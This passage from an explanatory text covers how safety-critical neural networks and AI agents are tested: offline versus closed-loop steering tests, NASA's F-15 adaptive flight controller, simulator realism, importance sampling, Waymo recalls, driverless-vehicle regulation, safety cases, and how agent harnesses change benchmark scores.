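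Even when the region is right, the property may be wrong. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder was distant and slow, and 35 networks broke this rule. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and that advice might have been to turn. The failed proof gave them a reason to reconsider the requirement, which they would not have had if the networks had satisfied it.

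The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only the networks' advice. Whether an aircraft stays clear of another depends on how quickly it turns, what the other aircraft does and what the network advises next. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that following the advice prevents collisions.

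## What does simulating the component and the whole system add?

Simulation lets a team test a network on scenes that nobody has filmed, and see what happens when the network's outputs change its later inputs. When a network steers a car, for example, each command affects where the car goes next and therefore what its camera sees, whereas a photograph of a stop sign stays the same whatever label a classifier gives it.

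Engineers can test a steering network in three ways. They can run it on recorded video and compare its steering angles with those of the human driver. They can run it on video from a simulator, which can supply fog, snow or unusual roads. Or they can let it steer a car in the simulator. The first two are offline tests, because the network doesn't control the car and its mistakes don't affect the next image. The third is a closed-loop, or online, test.

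### How small errors grow in a closed loop

Suppose a network makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps when it sees what a good driver would see, and a drive has 100 steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the average drive would contain 0.1 bad steps. But a mistake can take the car to a place where good drivers never go and the network had no training examples. In the worst case, the network then gets every remaining step wrong.

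Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for programs that learn by imitating an expert. Let *e* be the program's error rate per step in the situations the expert meets, and *T* the number of steps. They proved that the expected cost of its mistakes can be of order *eT*² instead of *eT*, if each bad step costs at most 1. The reason is that the first mistake happens at any given step with a probability of about *e* at most, and can spoil that step and all later ones. Adding up the possible losses gives

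*e*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this is about 5 bad steps per drive, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects. (The simpler limit *eT*² gives 10.) About one drive in ten would go wrong, and those drives would stay wrong for half their length on average. The offline score is 99.9% in both cases.

Most mistakes are less serious than this, because a car that drifts slightly can usually steer back. If the network needed five steps to recover from each mistake, the average drive would contain about 0.5 bad steps. The number of bad steps therefore depends on what the network does after a mistake, and video of a good driver contains few examples of recovering from one.

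### Steering networks that passed offline and left the lane

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of test on three networks from a public self-driving competition. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, calculate a steering angle from dashboard camera images. Their developers had trained them on 33,808 frames of real driving. On 5,614 frames from a second video, the networks' angles differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees.

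The researchers created 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Each scenario had 32 attributes, such as the weather and the shape of the road, and the researchers chose the 90 so that every possible pair of values appeared at least once. The simulator drove the car in the offline test and labelled each image with the correct steering angle, while the network steered in the closed-loop test.

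They counted a safety violation when the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. In the offline test, a network failed a scenario if its average error was at least 2.5 degrees. They chose this limit because a car travelling at 30 km/h and pointing 2.5 degrees off course moves about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, their cautious figure for a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Scenarios with a violation, out of 90 | Violations that the offline test missed | Scenarios failed offline | Of these, scenarios with a violation |
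|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar result earlier. In 50 scenarios, the offline test missed 22 of Autumn's 46 violations and 17 of Chauffeur's 41.

In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car that constantly points 1 degree too far left at 30 km/h drifts that distance in about 10 seconds. If the errors alternated between left and right, they would mostly cancel out. Both cases have the same average absolute error, so they get the same offline score.

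Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that large offline errors always led to violations. In the table, 74 of the 76 drives that failed the offline test had a violation. The two exceptions were very close to the limits and on short roads, where the car had little time to drift further. But the cars committed violations in 83% of all drives, so 76 drives picked at random would have included about 63 with a violation. Failing the offline test was a real warning, but a weaker one than "always" suggests. Passing it meant very little, because 77% of the drives that passed still had a violation.

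Violations this common show that the networks drove poorly in the simulator. They were trained on real video that showed only sunny weather, while the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. The two kinds of test might agree more often for a network that usually stays in its lane. The networks date from 2016, so the share of missed violations cannot be applied to current driving systems. But errors can accumulate in any system whose outputs affect its inputs.

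The simulated images were another possible source of error. To check them, the researchers matched 92 simulated sequences with stretches of real video that had similar steering angles. The average errors on simulated and real sequences differed by 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 2.0 for Chauffeur and 0.6 for Komanda. The researchers considered this close enough to use simulated images in place of real ones. That seems generous for Chauffeur, whose average error on the real test video was less than 2.0 degrees.

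Codevilla and colleagues had also found only a weak relationship between offline errors and driving performance in 2018, using networks trained on simulated images. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, Codevilla's group strengthened the relationship by scoring absolute instead of squared errors and by adding images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. The extra cameras probably helped because their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course.

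Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella later repeated the comparison and extended it to a small radio-controlled car. They found that offline failures did match whole-system failures, both in the simulator and on the physical car, when they used accurate labels and examined the images from just before a failure. This is evidence that averaging offline errors over a whole drive discards useful information. But a team has to let the network drive to find out where it fails, so the method is more useful for explaining failures than for replacing closed-loop tests.

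### Why component scores do not add up to system safety

Suppose a network fails to detect a pedestrian in 1% of video frames, and each pedestrian is in view for 100 frames. If the misses are independent, the network misses a typical pedestrian in a single frame, and a program that tracks people from frame to frame can fill the gap. The chance of ten misses in a row starting at a given frame is one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

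The network would also score 99% if it detected 99 pedestrians in every frame and never detected the hundredth, perhaps because that person was using a wheelchair. Tracking cannot help if the network never detects the person. The team can tell the two networks apart by scoring pedestrians instead of frames, and counting a pedestrian as missed if the network does not detect them in time for the car to brake.

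A system can also fail even when each component works correctly by itself. On the F-15, one program estimated the aircraft's coefficients from sensor readings, and the pre-trained network supplied the expected values for comparison. Mackall and colleagues warn that if the two datasets are in different forms, the system will compare the readings with the wrong model of the aircraft and produce erroneous coefficients. Testing the network against its own table would not reveal this mismatch.

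Other components can also hide a network's errors. If a car's radar detects the pedestrian that the camera network missed, the car brakes and passes the test. The car is safe in that situation, but the team may not discover the network's weakness until the radar fails. Closed-loop tests should therefore record each component's errors as well as the behaviour of the whole car.

### NASA's test levels for the F-15

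Mackall and colleagues describe four testbeds for the F-15's neural networks. Each one replaces more of the simulation with flight equipment.

| Testbed | What it consists of | What engineers can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Batch simulation | Models of the aerodynamics, engines and flight computers, all on an ordinary workstation | Repeated tests of the software's functions, including after each change |
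| Simulator 1 | Some flight hardware, with models of the flight control software | First tests with flight hardware |
| Simulator 2 | Flight hardware and the actual flight control system, with its backup computers | Checks of connections, computer timing and the effects of equipment failures |
| Aircraft | The aircraft itself, or its equipment connected to a simulation on the ground | Tests with the aircraft's own actuators, wiring and sensor noise |

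The engineers did as much testing as possible on the cheapest testbed and tested thoroughly at each level before moving to the next. This is sensible because a programming error costs far less to find on a workstation than in the air. But some errors cannot appear on a workstation. For example, a network may calculate the right coefficient but take too long on the flight computer.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a similar sequence that NASA used for a later F-15 network that kept learning in flight. Boeing connected the actual flight control computers to a model of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and pilots practised flying with simulated failures. This testing revealed several places where the cockpit controls and displays did not match the specification, which the project team decided it could tolerate.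 There were about 450 possible test configurations, so the engineers tested only a small subset.

### What the flights showed

NASA first flew the pre-trained network without giving it any control. Tech Briefs reports that the network received flight data while instruments recorded its outputs. This was still an offline test, even though it took place in the air. It let engineers check the network on live sensor data without endangering the aircraft.

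They then connected the network to a flight controller. FlightGlobal reports 15 flights over four weeks, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. NASA said the system worked extremely well overall but overshot slightly in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. Some pilots found it "a bit sloppy", although they were comparing it with a modified aircraft that handled much better than an ordinary F-15. The flights showed that the network could work in a real aircraft, but 15 flights were too few to show that it was reliable. Even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 18% per flight.

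In 2006, engineers gave the network that kept learning a harder task. They froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Moving the stick forward or back then made the aircraft roll more than it pitched, and the network was supposed to restore normal handling by adjusting its weights in flight.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report how two pilots rated the aircraft when they tried to hold a precise position beside another plane. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2, on a scale where lower is better.

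| Position of the frozen stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position for level flight | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The pilots' comments generally indicated that the network improved the pitch response. But in two of the tests, Pilot B experienced a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections kept the aircraft rocking from side to side.

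Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to the network's error limit. The network ignored errors below this limit so that it would not keep adjusting to trivial ones. The engineers had flown moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a software simulator and set the limit at 120% of the errors they observed. In the air, the roll errors stayed below the limit even during the oscillation, so the part of the network that corrected roll hardly changed. A calculation with the weights recorded in flight showed that a larger adjustment to one roll weight would have restored a normal response.

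The simulation had predicted the damaged aircraft's response to the stick fairly well. But the pilots were also part of the closed loop, and they adapted too, unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to counteract the roll. Pilot A's rating of the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights with the network off, apparently because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement in a test where the network came on later, and two pilots are too few to separate the effect of practice from that of the network.

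The results were better for a different failure, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the network improved the aircraft's stability. NASA also designed a new version of the controller to reduce the oscillations, and it performed significantly better in flight.

Flying the aircraft also exposed an error in a model of the forces on its structure. The engineers had limited the tests to manoeuvres for which the model predicted forces of at most 70% of the design limit. Bomben and colleagues report that forces on the ailerons, the roll controls on the wings, occasionally reached 84% of that limit. The team had hoped to run this model on board as a safety monitor, but the flight computer had too little memory, and they later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough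 anyway.

### A limiter between the network and the aircraft

The learning network never had full control of the F-15. Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, explain that it ran on a single computer, while the main flight controls ran on four. A program called a floating limiter checked the network's commands. It let small changes through and slowed larger ones. It switched the network off if the larger changes continued for too long, or immediately if a command went beyond a fixed range. The limits were meant to keep any sudden disturbance within 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

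The project tried to prove mathematically that the learning system was stable, but the result was inconclusive, so safety depended on a limiter that restricted what the network could do. This protected the pilots well, but it meant that a safe flight was evidence about the network and limiter together. Burken and Larson report that the limiter switched the network off 14 times. Some of the commands it stopped might have been dangerous and others harmless, and anyone who wanted to use the network without the limiter would need to know which.

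### Choosing the level of a test

Offline tests take by far the least time. A network fast enough to keep up with a camera at 20 frames a second can process the 5,614 test frames in under five minutes. In Ul Haq and colleagues' closed-loop tests, one scenario took up to 20 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer, so 90 scenarios could take as long as 45 hours for each network.

A team could save a lot of time if it could tell from offline results which closed-loop tests to skip. The researchers looked for a rule that predicts when the two kinds of test will agree, using more than 700 scenarios that took about 350 hours to simulate. Their best rule was right only 71% of the time, so they could not recommend skipping any closed-loop tests.

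Offline tests are still useful for rejecting weak networks early and for finding images that a network gets wrong. Simulated images extend these tests to rare conditions with little extra effort, if the network responds to them as it does to real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that offline testing is enough for a network that only warns the driver, because its errors do not accumulate. This is reasonable for measuring how often the warnings are correct, but offline tests cannot show how drivers react to them, and a driver who brakes at a false warning changes what the camera records next.

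Closed-loop simulation is worth doing whenever a network's outputs affect its inputs. It can also produce inputs for component tests that engineers might not think of. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) used it this way in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, on an early research model of the F-15's learning controller. They simulated 487 ten-second flights with different controller settings, and slightly more than half ended with the program producing invalid numbers.

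The researchers then tried to find the cause with a formal verifier, but it ran out of memory on the whole system. So they recorded the inputs to the roll network at the moment it failed, and gave the verifier only those inputs and that network's code. It traced the failure to a value that the code passed to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting the value fixed the problem. The software was a research model that never flew, and the high failure rate reflects the settings the researchers chose to try. But the same fault in an aircraft's controller could have been fatal.

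## When can a simulation result be trusted as safety evidence?

A simulated failure rate is evidence about the road only if the simulator resembles the road in the ways that matter for that failure. The rate is a weighted sum over scenarios, as it was for distribution shift:

simulated failure rate = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *f*(*s*) *r*(*s*)

Here *f*(*s*) is how often scenario *s* occurs in the simulator, and *r*(*s*) is the share of runs of that scenario in which the system fails. Unrealistic sensors, physics or road users make *r*(*s*) wrong, and an unrealistic mix of scenarios makes *f*(*s*) wrong. If repeating the same run can give different results, *r*(*s*) may depend on the computer running the simulation as well as the car. A team has to check each of these separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

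### Sensors and physics

A small error in the physics can decide whether a simulated car crashes. Once the brakes are on, a car stops in a distance of *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and *g* is 9.81 m/s². A simulated car braking from 72 km/h with μ set to 0.8 stops in 25.5 metres, just short of a pedestrian 27 metres away. If μ on the real road is 0.7, the car needs 29.1 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h.

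Engineers check a simulator's physics by driving the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and comparing speeds and distances. They check its simulated sensors by giving the network matched real and simulated images and comparing its outputs. In Ul Haq and colleagues' comparison, the outputs matched much more closely for two of the three steering networks than for the third. A simulator can be accurate enough for one network but not another, so engineers have to repeat the check when they retrain the network.

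Networks trained on real photographs may do badly on simulated ones only because they look artificial. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images* (2024), in which Amini and Nejati used programs that make simulator images look more like the real training images. The programs significantly narrowed the accuracy gap between real and simulated images for lane keeping and object detection, and the altered images revealed no fewer faults than the originals. A team that uses such a program still has to make sure it does not remove the glare or fog the test was meant to include.

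### Other road users

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording, but recorded drivers cannot react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind will drive into it, and the simulator will report a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Simulated drivers that react too well hide real crashes, because a car that cuts in carelessly will never hit anyone if the others always make room.

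Engineers can compare simulated traffic with recorded traffic on measures such as speed, distance between cars, yielding and near misses. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported that simulated drivers trained on recorded urban traffic reproduced both ordinary driving statistics and the rates, types and severity of real crashes. However, the researchers had used real crash patterns to refine the dangerous events, so the agreement partly reflects that tuning. Accurate predictions for a junction whose data they had not used would be stronger evidence. Even then, people may behave differently around a driverless car.

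### How often each scenario occurs

The team can estimate the frequency of common scenarios by counting them in driving records. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, the fleet takes about 14 minutes to collect 96 examples, which is enough to estimate a frequency to within 20%.

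Rare variants take much longer. If an arrangement of cones occurs in one zone in a million, the same fleet would need about 26 years to encounter it 96 times. Engineers then have to estimate the frequency by judgement or by multiplying the frequencies of the variant's parts, which works only if the parts occur independently. Rain and roadworks might be close to independent, but darkness and freeway lane closures probably are not, since crews often work at night.

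### When the same run gives different results

Simulators such as CARLA are supposed to produce the same drive each time a test is run with the same random seed. Engineers call a test flaky if its result changes although nothing in the test has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes flakiness in simulators to physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at once and may finish in a different order each time.

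In *Evaluating the impact of flaky simulators on testing autonomous driving systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) used two open-source simulators and five test setups, and found that flaky tests were common and could significantly change the results of an automated search for failures. Such a search keeps the worst result it has seen, so it may follow a random fluctuation instead of a real weakness. In a different setup, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

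Suppose a scenario causes a crash in 5% of runs. A team that runs it once after a software change will see it pass 95% of the time, even if the change did nothing. With ten runs, the team has only a 40% chance of seeing at least one crash, and it needs 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

Some researchers discard flaky tests. This is reasonable when building a dataset but risky in a safety assessment, because flaky results are probably most common when the car only just avoids a crash. Repeating these tests and reporting how often each one fails is safer.

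Another check is to run the same scenario in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes methods that prioritise failures that the simulators agree on, since these are less likely to come from a quirk of one program. Agreement is weaker evidence if the simulators share an assumption, such as the same friction or the same polite drivers. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still happen on a real road.

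### Reaching rare events

Even a perfect simulator wastes most of its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous scenarios more frequent and then correcting for the change. Let *f*(*x*) be the real probability of scenario *x*, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the accelerated test. The estimate of the failure rate from *n* runs is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*=1…*n*</sub> *I*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

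*I*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is 1 if run *i* ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. A scenario that is a thousand times more common in the test than on the road counts for a thousandth as much. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average, provided *q* is above zero for every scenario that can cause a failure on the road.

For example, suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one drive in 10,000, that the car hits 2% of these pedestrians, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 2 per million drives. The team makes the pedestrian appear in half of its simulated drives:

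| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drives with a pedestrian stepping out | 0.01% | 50% |
| Drives needed for about 100 crashes | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 100/50 million = 2 per million | 100 × 0.0002/10,000 = 2 per million |

Both estimates have a 95% margin of error of about 20%, but importance sampling needs only one drive for every 5,000 the other method needs. It also avoids a problem with search-based testing, where the share of failures depends more on the search than on the car. With importance sampling, the team knows how much more often it has made each scenario occur, so it can correct for the increase.

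A poor choice of *q* can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the car also hits every cyclist who crosses against a red light, and that such a cyclist appears in one real drive in 10,000 but only one drive in a million under *q*. The true crash rate is then 102 per million. A test of 10,000 drives has a 99% chance of containing no such cyclist, so the team would usually still estimate about 2 per million. The formula is right on average only because about one test in a hundred includes such a cyclist and produces an estimate that is far too high.

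### A thousand to a hundred thousand times faster

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used a neural network to choose the dangerous events. The network controls the surrounding cars and learns when one of them should, for example, cut in sharply. Most moments of driving contain nothing dangerous, so the network learns very little from them. The researchers made the training data "dense" by removing those moments and connecting the critical ones.

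They tested the method with a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that it was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. If the same factor applied to RAND's 275 million miles, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough.

The speed-up assumes that the model of ordinary traffic, which supplies *f*, is right and that the network gives some probability to every manoeuvre that could cause a crash. The real car's cameras could not see the simulated cars, so the trials tested the car's decisions much more than its ability to detect other vehicles. Because the method varies what other drivers do, it cannot discover a badly marked lane closure unless somebody puts lane closures into the scenario model.

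An error in that model directly affects the result. If pedestrians in the earlier example actually step out on one drive in 2,000, the true crash rate is 10 per million, five times the estimate. The confidence interval would still be about 1.6 to 2.4, because it covers only random variation within the simulator. Ten million more drives would make the interval much narrower but would not correct the estimate.

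The team can at least find out which assumptions matter by repeating the calculation with a range of plausible frequencies. It can do this without new simulations by applying new weights to the old runs.

### Simulators that learn from data

Some recent simulators learn from recordings to generate sensor data, instead of computing it from a programmed model of the scene. In February 2026, Waymo presented one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's simulator produces both camera and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser light), and the examples included a tornado and an elephant.

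A learned driving simulator can test a car on scenes that engineers could never stage, which makes it useful for finding failures. Using it to estimate a failure rate is much harder. For example, nobody has recordings of many driverless cars encountering tornadoes, so nobody can check whether the simulated wind moves debris correctly or how often such a scene should appear. If the simulator and the driving software learned from the same fleet's recordings, both may also be weakest on the scenes missing from those recordings.

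Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, took a more cautious approach. They left the physics and the road to a conventional simulator and used image-generating networks only to change the scene's appearance, such as the weather. A second program rejected images in which the generator had altered the road, with a false-positive rate as low as 3%. The tests revealed new failures. Errors of a few percent matter little when an engineer can inspect each failure, but they are far too large for estimating a failure rate of one in a million.

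### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo had a large simulation programme when it launched its service, and its crash record is good, but it recalled its software several times in 2025 and 2026 after failures on the road. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo described this recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

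Waymo's cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. This is a negative flip in a whole system, because the old feature caused the problem only after an update to another part.

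The first known case occurred on September 22, soon after Waymo had installed the release widely, and the company found it by monitoring its cars in service. It installed a correction between November 5 and 17, "following successful validation". By then its cars had received 12 citations, though none of those cars had hit anyone. The filing shows that the checks before the August release did not stop the behaviour, but it does not describe those checks, so we cannot tell from it whether a simulator lacked the scene, represented it wrongly or was not used.

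Cars still passed stopped school buses after the correction. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes one case in which a car stopped and prompted a remote operator to say whether the bus had active signals. The operator wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. A test that covers only the software, or assumes that the operator is always right, cannot reveal this failure.

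### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. CNA's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* reported on May 21 that Waymo had suspended its freeway service throughout the US. Waymo later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

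At 10,000 construction zones a day, the fleet would have passed through about 380,000 between April 11 and May 18. The 13 entries that Waymo dates in the filing amount to about one for every 29,000 zones. This average is not much use, because most of the 10,000 zones may be on city streets, and the filing mentions other events without counting them. The entries were also clustered, with seven cars on one day. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so those seven may be evidence about only one scene.

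The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car if it may be inside one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone entries caused no collisions or injuries.

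CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that these incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. So whatever evidence Waymo had for the remedy was insufficient, but its simulator may still have been accurate. The tests could have used closures too similar to the earlier ones, or the company could have accepted too high a failure rate. The recall filing does not mention simulation.

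In a third case, accurate sensors would not have been enough. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in anyway. A simulation test would count the same behavior as a failure only if someone had already decided that the car must stop.

### What regulators ask for besides a passed test

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. One set, UN Regulation No 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a parallel global technical regulation under a separate treaty, whose parties include the United States and China. Under its own treaty, Regulation No 185 does not bind countries that give notice of their disagreement (United Nations, 2026).

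According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also have an audited safety management system for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life, and must monitor and report the vehicle's performance after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

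The rules set few fixed tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring than on strict methods with pass/fail criteria. This suits driving software, since a fixed list of scenarios would soon become a public test set that manufacturers could tune their cars to pass. But it leaves much to the judgement of the authority that reads the evidence.

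Simulators must meet credibility requirements of their own. A late amendment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* adds that the rules set no numerical threshold for accuracy. rFpro sells simulators, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, a single threshold would make little sense, because the accuracy needed depends on the network and the failure. Officials considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules still have to settle credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to a later meeting summary from GlobalAutoRegs.

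Three other documents deal more directly with machine learning or autonomy:

| Document | Applies to | What it asks for besides test scores |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous products, including driverless cars | A safety case, independent assessment and measurements in service that test its assumptions |
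| EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 (2024) | Aviation systems that assist or work with people | A defined range of operating conditions, evidence that the data cover it, and checks of the trained model on its final hardware |

UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for safety performance, and ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), not yet a full international standard. The paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers only networks that finish learning before approval, so it would exclude the F-15 controller that learned in flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

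### How a safety case works

A safety case ties each piece of evidence to a claim through an argument. For freeway construction zones, part of one might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument that connects them |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes closed lanes | Scores on labelled images of closures in cities kept out of training | The images cover the layouts and lighting that the car will meet |
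| It gives closures priority over lesser hazards | Closed-loop simulation of closures with other hazards nearby | Simulated cones and drivers are realistic enough for this decision |
| It leaves safely if it enters a closed lane | Track tests, including requests to a remote operator | The operator will answer correctly and quickly enough |
| Entries are rare in service | Monitoring of every freeway trip | The monitoring would detect an entry |

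The last column is the most valuable. Even if the car handled 10,000 simulated closures, somebody still has to explain why those closures represent the ones on real freeways. Writing the explanation down lets an assessor dispute it and lets the company notice when events have disproved it.

Critics object that a safety case can end up defending a conclusion its writers already believe. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard and suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, which seemed to make a careful search for hazards unnecessary.

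A company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles could make the same mistake. Independent assessors help if they can see failed tests as well as successful ones and their job is to find hazards that the argument omits. The company can also state in advance which events would prove a claim wrong. If it claims that its cars recognize closed lanes, for example, it should reexamine the argument if a car enters a clearly marked construction zone even once.

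## What do tests show about language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Someone gives it a task in plain language. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Because an agent's actions change its later inputs, as a steering network's do, testers have to run it in a closed loop. They usually test it in a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix.

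A language-model agent's inputs are much harder to sample than photographs of road signs, because people can ask for anything and the agent may open any file or web page. The right answer is also harder to define, since many programs could repair the same fault. A program or another language model usually serves as the test oracle. A confidence bound for an agent's success rate still applies only to one fixed system and one rule for what counts as success, and testers have to choose both.

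### Two scores for one model on the same day

Engineers call the software between a model and its tools a harness. It determines what input the model gets at each step, including how much of the model's earlier work.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves, and the score compares how many moves they take with how many human players take. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarize the history when it gets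 long.

The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, changing the harness added 36 to 80 points. Changing the reasoning effort made a difference of 45 points with the Standard harness but only 3 with the other, so even a finding such as "more reasoning helps" depends on the harness.

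OpenAI had investigated the cause in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

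OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. Such tests are reasonable for a customer choosing an OpenAI product, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. But OpenAI looked for better settings because the score was surprisingly low. A company has much less reason to investigate a harness that makes its model look too good, so the settings companies recommend will tend to be flattering.

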